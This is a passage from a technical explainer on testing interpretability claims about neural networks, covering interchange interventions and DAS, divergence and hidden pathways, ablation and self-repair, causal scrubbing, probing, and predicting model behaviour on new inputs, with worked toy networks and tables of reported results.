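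A more direct approach is to separately test the direction along which a fitted linear map measures differences and the direction in which it moves the activations. The researcher can first swap only along the measuring direction, after removing any overlap with the direction of movement, and see whether the output changes. They can then check whether ordinary inputs with different values of the variable produce activations that differ along the direction of movement. The diagonal in the three-neuron network fails both tests, since swapping $h_1$ doesn't change the output and $h_2$ never varies.

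Neither result is conclusive. A network may store a variable in several places, so that changing one of them has no effect, and inputs may differ along a steering direction for reasons unrelated to the variable. But if both tests fail, the connection at that site probably comes from the map rather than the network.

A parasite feature still gives control over the model's output. With the fitted map, someone can make Pythia's verbs depend on the gender of their subjects, even in sentences not used to fit the map. Defenders of DAS can fairly call that a discovery about the model, but it doesn't show what determines Pythia's verbs when no one intervenes.

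## Checking for unnatural activations and missing parts

The swaps that made Pythia's verbs depend on gender moved its activations into a region that ordinary sentences had not reached. Swaps often do this, even when the map has not joined two unrelated directions. The new output may then depend on parts of the network that have no effect in ordinary runs.

Take a network that computes its output from four neurons:

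$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

For every input $x$, the neurons $h_3$ and $h_4$ hold $x$, while $h_1$ and $h_2$ both hold $2 - x$ and cancel, so the output is $x$. The base input $x = 1$ gives the activations (1, 1, 1, 1), and the source input $x = -1$ gives (3, 3, −1, −1). Copying only $h_2$ from the source into the base gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and the output becomes 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, the same output as the source.

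The same happens for every pair, so IIA is 100% for a program in which $h_2$ carries $x$ to the output. But no input makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ, and copying both doesn't change the output. Grant and colleagues, who give a version of this example, think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. Unnatural combinations in general are much more common.

### How far swaps move the activations

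Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If the source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (0, 1), a swap that takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swaps always produce natural activations only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every value of the others. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition.

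*Divergence*, the gap between altered and natural activations, can be measured by matching each altered activation with a natural one it is supposed to resemble, then computing the earth mover's distance between the two sets. This is roughly the average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. The distance between two sets of natural activations serves as a baseline.

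Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three methods: mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two groups of inputs to an activation; reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder; and the version of DAS that Wu, Geiger and colleagues had used on Alpaca's price task. Divergence exceeded the baseline for all three, but Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong.

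Reporting divergence takes little extra work. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies how a model arrives at the confidence it states in words, compares altered activations in Gemma 3 with the originals. The altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, and natural activations differed from one another by about as much. As a control, the study also intervened at the next token position. In layer 25, the activations changed by a similarly small amount at both positions, but the intervention restored 24.3% of the model's confidence at the original position and none at the next. General disruption therefore can't explain the effect, though a small change can still activate an unusual pathway.

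### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect what later layers compute. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a value $b$, which is 1 when another variable $a$ is low and 3 when $a$ is high. Putting $b = 1$ into a run with high $a$ creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but $b$ is still positive, so the output cannot change.

Unnatural combinations are sometimes worth creating deliberately, because if two variables always go together in the data, only an unnatural swap can separate them and show which one the network uses. Banning all divergence from natural activations would therefore rule out a useful experiment.

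Divergence is *pernicious*, in Grant and colleagues' term, when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. They demonstrate this with three hidden units and a score $s$, where a positive score means class A:

$$r_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$

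$$r_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \quad s = r_1 + r_2 + r_3$$

Each class has two kinds of input. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a class-B activation should make it a class-A activation.

| Activations | $r_1, r_2, r_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
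| Class B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the shift: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the shift: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifts succeed, but the first does so only through $r_3$, which is inactive for every natural input, so it provides no evidence about how the network normally recognizes class A.

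Grant and colleagues suggest checking such a success by moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. In the first case, this silences $r_3$ and the score falls to 0. However, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class-A activations, and the network doesn't classify that average as class A. In the second case, the score also falls to 0, although $r_3$ was never active. The check can therefore reject successes that used no silent unit.

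A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C and a context value $v$. After the first shift, classes A and B both score 0.25, a tie that goes to A, and C scores $v - 0.5$. The intervention seems to work until $v$ exceeds 0.75, when the answer becomes C. In an ordinary run, C scores only $v - 1$, so $v$ would have to exceed 1.25 for C to win. Testing only small values of $v$ would miss the problem. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend repeating interventions in different contexts and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

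### The counterfactual latent loss

One way to reduce divergence is to penalize it while training the alignment map. For each swap, the program determines which variable values the altered activations should now represent. The researcher finds natural inputs with those values and averages their activations at the site. This average, $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, is the *counterfactual latent vector*, and the training loss becomes

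$$L = L_{\mathrm{DAS}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h' - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h', h_{\mathrm{CL}})\right)$$

where $h'$ is the activation after the swap, $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On Alpaca's price task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Because the task involves continuous amounts, the existing data had few natural inputs with exactly the right values, so Grant and colleagues had to generate an input for each swap.

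They also tried a version that penalizes divergence only within the subspaces matched to program variables. They tested it on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes. Training on this penalty instead of the usual DAS loss lowered the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was 99.7% with the usual loss and 99.9% with the penalty.

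Maps trained with the penalty also worked better on a new set of classes. Across 30 trained maps, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on new classes. This is encouraging, but the 30 maps came from only three ways of training on artificial data. The penalty also pulls activations towards an average, and in the example above, the network did not recognize the average of two class-A activations. As Grant and colleagues acknowledge, less divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

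### Why distance is a poor warning sign

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether divergence can identify successes that come from hidden pathways. Liu and Chen added such pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. Liu and Chen could tell which successes depended on the pathways by switching them off after an intervention.

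Distance from the nearest natural activation was a poor warning sign that a success depended on a planted pathway. We can see this by comparing pairs of successes, one that depended on a planted pathway and one that didn't. When the task was to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she", the first was farther from natural activations in only 21% to 46% of pairs, depending on the model and the type of pathway, so the false successes tended to lie closer. On the other task, making verbs agree with their subjects, the first was farther in at most 62% of pairs.

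Liu and Chen's alternative tests the neurons after the site. They record each neuron's range in natural runs that give the same answer, then repeat the intervention while holding every neuron within its range. If the answer depends on unusual activity, much of the model's preference for it should disappear. This test ranked the false success higher 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. Some of these pathways consisted of new neurons that were silent in natural runs, so holding them at zero was nearly the same as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen treat those results only as a sanity check.

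The figure fell to between 39% and 70% on the three larger models when the pathway used an unusual combination of neurons whose individual activations stayed in range. A version that compares whole patterns of activity helped in some of these cases, but not reliably.

Training the map makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the more visible types, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. DAS rewards only the output, so training does not favor the route the model normally uses. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to less than 5%.

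These planted pathways were easy to trigger, and real models may have few like them. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS in Qwen from using the main directions of variation or the direction that ordinary DAS had found, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement relied on neurons outside their natural range. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't rule out pathways that keep every neuron within its range.

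### Does the network need the subspace?

A successful swap shows that changing a subspace is *sufficient* to change the output while the rest of the network runs as usual. The subspace is *necessary* for a task if the network does worse without it, which a researcher can test by ablating the subspace.

A researcher can ablate activations by setting them to zero, setting them to their average, or replacing them with their values from a random input (*resampling*). Resampling keeps each value realistic, but it adds little evidence when the subspace has high IIA, because it amounts to an interchange intervention with a random source. If swaps change the output as the program predicts, random swaps are bound to make the network give wrong answers to the original inputs. Using zero or the average removes the variation in the subspace, which gives more independent evidence about its role.

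The result also depends on what is removed. In the previous section's three-neuron network, whose output is $2h_2 + h_3$, the diagonal between the disconnected neuron $h_1$ and the dormant neuron $h_2$ had an IIA of 100%. For an input of 1, removing the diagonal component from $(h_1, h_2) = (1, 0)$ leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Setting both neurons to zero also removes that component but leaves the output at 1, so the drop doesn't show that the network needs the diagonal.

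The ablation itself has activated the dormant neuron. The researcher can avoid this by removing the whole plane (here, both neurons) instead of a single direction, as Sutter and colleagues did for the carry in addition. Their comparison with random planes is just as important, because an ablation can damage a network in ways unrelated to the variable.

### When other parts compensate

A small drop after an ablation is hard to interpret because later parts of a network may compensate for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this *self-repair* for individual attention heads. A head's *direct effect* is the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, without passing through later components. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should lower the logit by that amount, so they define

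$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on general text in many later heads across several families of models. The repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better with the head removed.

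One cause is that a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. By a rough estimate, this restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

Another cause is that some neurons partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

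*Copy Suppression* (2023) examined self-repair in GPT-2 Small on IOI, the task of choosing between two names. When the three main heads that copy the correct name were ablated, two heads that normally reduce the model's preference for that name accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads had contributed little before the ablation but began to help after it.

The small drop after ablating a head correctly measures its net contribution when a later neuron cancels most of its output, but understates what the head did in the original run when a backup takes over. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can check which later components changed and what each was doing before the ablation. If backups took over, removing them as well should cause a larger drop.

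Rushing and Nanda's measure suits components that write directly to the answer. A variable that acts only through later layers may have almost no direct effect even if the answer depends on it, so the researcher has to look for compensation in the layers that read the variable.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tests whether a hypothesis has left out something the network needs by randomizing everything that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. Ablating a subspace doesn't test for such omissions. An interchange intervention doesn't either, because everything outside the swapped subspace keeps running on the base input.

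Suppose a network is claimed to run the program $u = (a \text{ AND } b)$, $y = (u \text{ OR } c)$, with one part holding $u$ and another holding $c$. The test works backwards from the output.

1. Choose a reference input, such as (1, 0, 0). Here $u = 0$ and $c = 0$, so the correct answer is 0.
2. For the part that holds $u$, pick a random input with the same $u$, such as (0, 1, 1), and use that input to compute the part's activations.
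3. Do the same for $c$ with another random input, such as (1, 1, 0).
4. Continue upstream. To compute $u$ for (0, 1, 1), take $a$ from any input with $a = 0$ and $b$ from any input with $b = 1$.
5. For all parts that the hypothesis leaves out, use activations from a random input, such as (1, 1, 1).
6. Let the network finish, compare its output with the reference input's correct answer, and average the loss over many repetitions.

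The correct answer for each input in steps 2, 3 and 5 is 1, but the network should still output 0 if the hypothesis is right. Redwood Research reports the result as a percentage of performance recovered, where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels.

Causal scrubbing keeps every program variable at its reference value, changes everything else, and checks whether the network still performs well, whereas an interchange intervention changes a program variable. Causal scrubbing can also give two later parts of the network different versions of the same activation, to test whether information matters along one route but not another. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

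Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Three attention heads supposedly do the final checks. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance when it also specified where two of those heads get their information, 84% when it specified this only for the third head, and 72% when it specified this for all three.

The second case was *induction*, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. The standard simple account recovered only 35%. Allowing the model to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with a few other additions, raised this to 86%. The 35% is evidence of an omission in the simple account that successful swaps might not have revealed.

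It is much less clear what 72% or 86% means. One of the method's developers later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret such numbers. They suggested judging an explanation by whether it helps with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. Percentages for different hypotheses are also hard to compare, because a more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements and so faces a harder test. A hypothesis under which everything matters allows no replacements and so recovers 100%.

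### False hypotheses that survive scrubbing

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on artificial networks with known programs. One network adds four digits in a certain order, and the researchers tested hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. The loss was zero for the right order and grew as hypotheses got more of the order wrong. But they also found false hypotheses that passed.

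In one example, a network is meant to add a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1. It uses every number, but its answer is always 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the network ignores the last entry, scrubbing replaces that entry at random. This makes the answer right in a quarter of cases, doubles the error to 4 in another quarter, and changes nothing in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100%. The researchers advise looking at the loss on each input, which would show these opposite changes, and being particularly careful with networks that perform poorly.

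A network can also pass scrubbing while using a different program inside one of the hypothesized parts. If the hypothesis is only that some part sorts a list, scrubbing cannot show which sorting algorithm that part uses. Excluding rival programs requires a hypothesis that specifies the intermediate steps.

Redwood Research describes three further problems. Some circuits suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply but only interfere with it when it does, so leaving them out of the hypothesis can make the rule seem to explain more of the performance than it does. Scrubbing can also remove harmful correlations between parts, which makes the altered network perform better than it should if the score is to reflect the hypothesis's accuracy. And if two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which of them a part detects.

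How the researcher samples the leftover parts also matters. Redwood Research takes all the leftover inputs to a step from the same random input, because otherwise the result would depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. Under this default, the false diagonal in the three-neuron network passes. Keeping the diagonal at its reference value and taking everything else from one other input is an interchange intervention with the reference as its source, so the output is correct every time.

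If the leftover component of $h_1$ and $h_2$ comes from an input $x'$ and $h_3$ comes from another input $x''$, the output is $x - x' + x''$ instead of $x$. If all inputs are 1 or −1, the output has the wrong sign a quarter of the time. Sampling the leftover parts separately therefore tests a hypothesis with only one variable more strictly, but it also creates more unnatural combinations.

### Reading the results together

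The table applies to a site with high IIA on swaps that should change the output. "Removal" means ablating the whole subspace or plane, and its effect is measured relative to the effect of removing random subspaces of the same size.

| Further result | Most likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Little divergence, and removal hurts | Ordinary runs probably use the subspace | Scrub for missing parts |
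| Large divergence, but the effect survives when later neurons stay in their natural ranges | The divergence is probably harmless for this claim | Repeat the swaps in other contexts |
| Large divergence, and the effect disappears under that restriction | The swap probably relies on a hidden pathway and supports only a control claim | Refit the map with a penalty on unnatural activity |
| Removal has no effect, and nothing later compensates | The network probably doesn't use the subspace for this task | Look for the variable elsewhere |
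| Removal has no effect, but later parts take over | Undecided | Remove the backups too |
| Removal hurts, but random removals hurt as much | The ablation is causing general damage | Use a milder ablation |
| Removal hurts, but scrubbing recovers little | The network probably uses the subspace, but the hypothesis is incomplete or partly wrong | Add the missing parts one at a time |
| Scrubbing recovers nearly everything, but removal has no effect | The hypothesis may be too broad, or errors may cancel | Check the loss on each input and make the hypothesis more specific |

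If IIA is low but removal hurts task performance far more than random removals do, the task probably depends on something at the site. The network may store a different variable there, or the search may have failed to find the right map.

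## Adding probes and tests of behaviour on new inputs

Swaps, ablations and scrubbing all alter a network's activations, so their results depend partly on how the network responds to activations it might never produce on its own. Probes and tests on new inputs leave the activations unaltered. Probes show which of the program's variables can be decoded from the activations, and tests on new inputs show whether the network's behaviour still matches the program's.

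### What a probe measures

In the price task, a language model classifies a price as inside or outside two bounds. Probing for the variable "the price is above the lower bound" takes four steps.

1. Run the network on many prompts and label each one with the variable's true value.
2. Record the activations at one site, without changing the network.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from those activations.
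4. Test the classifier on new prompts, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label.

A probe learns to predict the variable's value, whereas DAS learns to produce the right output after a swap. A probe's score therefore doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations. Most probes are linear because, as *Pareto Probing* (2020) explains, a complex probe may largely learn the task itself. Flexible alignment maps have the same problem, and control tasks help detect it in both.

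Repeating the procedure for every layer and token shows where the variable becomes readable. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) suggests probing first to choose sites for interventions, since probes take much less compute. Probes can also test the order of a program's steps. If the program compares the price with each bound before it combines the results, the comparisons should become readable no later than the answer.

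However, a variable can be readable before the network has computed it. Suppose two neurons hold the inputs $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1. A linear probe can read $a$ AND $b$ from them by checking whether $a + b > 1.5$, even if the network never combines the two. But a linear probe can't read whether $a$ equals $b$ from these neurons. For any weights, the weighted sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no threshold can separate the equal inputs from the unequal ones. If a linear probe can read equality from a later layer, the network has done at least some of the computation needed to get it.

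The price comparison resembles AND in this respect. If a site encodes both the price and the lower bound as directions, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and check the sign. High probe accuracy may therefore mean only that the site encodes both numbers.

### Readable information that a network doesn't use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them with the task. A probe could still detect tense in one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

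Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% but was again nearly the same for both kinds of training. In an artificial task that required comparing only the first letters of two strings, a probe could detect a letter that the researchers had inserted at random. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that failing to find a property can be more informative than finding it.

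In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a given property to predict words by removing information about that property. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no such probe did noticeably better than guessing. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Its accuracy before the removal was about 94%.

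| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 13.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86.1% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

The probe for phrase starts was 26 points better than guessing, but removing this information did not lower the model's performance. Removing information about names lowered performance by 11 points, although the probe for names was only 7 points better than guessing. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy did not track how much performance fell when the information was removed.

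In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, so BERT may have used that information slightly in this case.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that, with the removal method used here, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of three cases. Two newer methods avoided this problem. The large drops in the table are therefore less certain. The result for phrase starts is safer, because removing too much would exaggerate the harm, but BERT could still have used information that a linear probe cannot read.

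Later work has found similar gaps. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe that distinguishes true from false statements into sparse-autoencoder features and ablated different sets of them. The model's behaviour changed in 17.6% of cases when the ablated features were chosen partly by their activations, nearly three times as often as when they were the features closest to the probe's direction.

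*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives three reasons why a good probe score doesn't show that the network uses the property being probed. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, later layers may not use the property, or a flexible probe may fit noise.

### When probes and swaps disagree

Probes and interchange interventions can fail for different reasons, so comparing their results helps narrow down the explanation. In the table below, "high IIA" means high accuracy on swaps that should change the output.

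| Probe | IIA | A plausible cause | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The site holds the variable, and later layers use it | The map has made a parasite feature |
| High | Low | Later layers ignore the variable at this site | Copies elsewhere keep the answer the same, or DAS missed the right subspace |
| Low | High | Later layers compute the variable from what the site holds | A flexible alignment map computes it |
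| Low | Low | The variable isn't at this site | The network stores it in a form that neither method can find |

High scores on both measures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a parasite feature needs a direction that separates the inputs, and a linear probe finds such directions. For example, the carry in Llama's layer 20 would probably score well on both, although Llama's output barely depends on the plane that the map found there.

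*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking* reports a high probe score without a matching intervention effect. Probes were almost perfect at every layer in two multimodal models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL, intervening on either one direction or 16 dimensions didn't have the selective effect the researchers were looking for. Probes that succeed at every layer also don't help researchers choose a site for the intervention.

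*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of disagreement in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens for parts of the image that contain objects affected the answer, but a linear probe could barely read the count from them. This may be because each token holds only local information that the model has not yet added up. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the same tokens, but they no longer affected the answer. The middle-layer result shows the risk in Elazar and colleagues' assumption that a model cannot use information that a probe cannot read.

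When both scores are low, the first thing to check is whether the search was good enough. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), swaps for the carry in four-digit addition gave the exact predicted answer in 1 of 64 held-out tests (1.6%) for one version of a model and 8 of 64 (12.5%) for another. The rotations were trained on only 1,024 pairs, so these results are weak evidence that the carry is missing.

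### Writing down predictions for new inputs

Anyone can test a program's predictions about behaviour without access to the network's activations. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between an algorithm and the function it computes with a cash register, which could add in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. These methods all give the same correct totals, but their mistakes might differ. If the register drops every carry, it gets 2 for 9 + 3 when adding in decimal, but 1010 (ten) when adding in binary.

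For the price task, consider three programs:

- *Number comparison* checks whether the price is above the first bound and below the second.
- *Text comparison* makes the same two checks but compares the amounts character by character from the left, as in alphabetical order.
- *Midpoint* finds the point halfway between the bounds and checks whether the price is within half the distance between them.

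All three programs give the same answers when every amount has one digit before the decimal point and the lower bound comes first, as in the prompts on which Wu and colleagues tested Alpaca. The programs can give different answers on other inputs.

| Bounds and price | Number comparison | Text comparison | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 and 8.00, price 5.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8.00 and 12.00, price 9.00 | Yes | No | Yes |
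| 8.00 and 3.00, price 5.00 | No | No | Yes |

In the second row, text comparison puts 9.00 after 12.00 because 9 comes after 1. In the third row, the first two programs treat 8.00 as the lower bound, but the midpoint and the distance are the same in either order of the bounds. A researcher should write down such predictions before testing, since it's easy to adjust a program afterwards to fit what the network did.

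The network's errors can distinguish programs even within the usual range. None of these programs makes errors there, so to predict the network's errors, the researcher first has to assume which step it performs imprecisely. If the bounds are 3.00 and 7.00 and the network places the midpoint 0.30 too high, it will wrongly reject 3.10 and wrongly accept 7.10. If it instead compares the price with each bound separately and misplaces only the lower one, the errors will occur only near 3.00.

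To test this, the researcher can fix the bounds, raise the price in small steps, and record where the answer changes from no to yes and back to no. Across many pairs of bounds, an imprecise midpoint moves both changeover points in the same direction, and an imprecise width moves them in opposite directions, while independent errors in the two comparisons move each point separately.

### The Alpaca study

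*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) was the first of these studies to use the price task. Its four candidate programs included midpoint and number comparison, but not text comparison. The two that compare the price with a bound scored highest. Méloux and colleagues cite the study as an example of how few of the vast number of possible programs anyone has tried.

The study extended DAS to learn the size of the swapped subspace as well as the rotation, and used 20,000 training examples. The successful subspaces used 5% to 10% of the available dimensions. The comparisons were easiest to find around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and again at the last token of the prompt. Scores dropped for the tokens in between, which suggests that the model copies the results to the end before it answers.

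Wu and colleagues then checked whether the fitted maps still worked after changes that shouldn't affect a comparison.

| Prompts | Variables tested | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, used for fitting | Lower comparison | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| New bounds of 2.51 and 5.51 | Lower comparison | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| An irrelevant sentence added at the start | Both comparisons | 0.84 | 0.83 |
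| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | Both comparisons | 0.84 | 0.83 |

These tests helped to rule out accidental matches. When Wu and colleagues fitted maps to a randomly initialized copy of the same architecture, IIA reached 69%, about what one would get by always giving the most common answer. IIA fell to 0% on all of these tests.

The new bounds are a weaker test of the program because both pairs are exactly 3.00 apart. A program that accepts any price within 1.50 of the midpoint would answer correctly for both, but it would wrongly reject a price of 3.00 when the bounds are 2.00 and 8.00. The main experiment varied the distance between the bounds, so Alpaca probably doesn't use this shortcut in general, but the transfer from one pair of bounds to the other doesn't rule it out.

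We learn more about the network from changing the answer words. With the new words, IIA fell in the last few layers at the end of the prompt, but the earlier comparison sites transferred well. This fits a program that finishes its comparisons before it chooses a word.

### Predicting when an answer is right

These checks tested whether swaps still worked on changed prompts. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a known program could predict which new prompts a model would answer correctly. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: a price task, the names task (IOI), naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter.

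They first fitted rotations using prompts the model had answered correctly. For the price task, the lower comparison was in layers 8 to 10 and the upper one in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the price. Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, then tests whether a new prompt produces the variable values the program requires.

1. Take a new prompt with bounds of £3 and £8 and a price of £5. The model answers yes, so both comparisons should be True.
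2. Take a familiar prompt that the model answered correctly, such as one with bounds of $4 and $9 and a price of $2. Here the lower comparison is False and the answer is no.
3. Copy the lower comparison from the new prompt into the familiar one. The program now says yes, because $2 is below $9.
4. Check whether the model says yes too. Repeat this for both comparisons and many familiar prompts. A low share of matches predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt was wrong.

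A second method, *value probing*, trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the same subspace. If the classifier is unsure of the value, the method predicts that the network will answer incorrectly.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the probabilities the model gave its own words, and with probes trained directly to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Replacing the dollar sign lowered the model's accuracy on the price task from 96% to 91%.

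| Method, on the price task | Usual prompts | Another currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities, best version | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| Correctness probe at the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Correctness probe at the program's variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The correctness probes predicted best on the usual prompts but lost most of their advantage when the symbol changed. Counterfactual simulation lost much less. It was the best method in 8 of 10 changed settings across the five tasks and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. With Chinese names in the names task, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's probabilities.

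The result depends on how one scores the output. The figures in the table come from extracting the model's answer from its text. A simpler version used the probabilities of the first words and scored only 0.624 with the new currency symbol, no better than the ordinary baselines. Simulation also did worse than the model's probabilities on longer Harry Potter passages, scoring 0.860 compared with 0.931.

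The best way to judge whether the site matters is to compare the same kind of correctness probe at different sites. In all six changed settings for prices, names and cities, the probe did better at the program's variables than at the last token of the prompt. For multiple choice and Harry Potter, where the variable was at the last token, the results were practically the same. These results are good evidence that variables found through swaps help predict behaviour beyond the swaps.

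Huang and colleagues' predictions on new inputs are weaker evidence for a particular program. They took their programs from earlier work and didn't compare them with rivals, so another program with similar variables might have predicted just as well. For a simple task such as naming a city's country, the method checks whether the model's answer survives when they place it in other prompts. An unstable answer could be a sign of error whatever program the model runs. They also predicted only whether an answer was right, and a program would gain more support if it predicted which wrong answer the model gave.

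In Huang and colleagues' experiments, IIA and the prediction of whether the model would answer correctly improved together, but only until IIA approached 100%. Some early layers had high IIA but were poor predictors of correctness. The researchers suggest that the model easily computes the variables found in these layers, even when its final answer is wrong. If two sites have similar IIA, they would prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

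They also noticed that when the price is below the lower bound, the model seems to answer no without checking the upper bound. This shortcut never changes an ordinary answer, so tests of behaviour alone wouldn't reveal it. But a value for the upper comparison taken from such a prompt may be meaningless, and a claim that the model compares the numbers step by step would need a small correction.

### Programs that hold on a narrow range

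A network may match a program on the tested range by coincidence. Comparing amounts as text gives the same results as comparing them as numbers when the amounts have one digit, and an IIA of 100% on those amounts wouldn't show which program the network runs if the two programs' variables always had the same values. But a program that matches the network only on a limited range isn't necessarily a false description of it, just as a pocket calculator that fails on nine-digit numbers still adds smaller ones. The program is less useful, though, if explanations should predict new cases, as Geiger and colleagues argue.

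How the researcher chose the range matters more than how narrow it is. As with the regions of a combined model, the researcher should be able to describe the range in advance or confirm it on new inputs. "Amounts below ten dollars" meets this standard. "The prompts on which the swaps worked" does not, because the swaps succeed on those prompts by definition and the researcher can't use the range to predict which new prompts they will work on.

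A careful claim about Alpaca might read: "On prompts with this wording, amounts from 0.00 to 9.99 and bounds 2.50 to 7.50 apart, changing a subspace near layer 10 changes the answer as the comparison with the lower bound would. Alpaca answers 85% of these prompts correctly." This gives the format, the range and the network's accuracy, and claims only that the subspace controls the answer. If the author has tested wider bounds or longer amounts, the results belong beside the claim, even if they are bad. If nobody has tested them, the claim should not cover those inputs.

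### Locating a failure on new inputs

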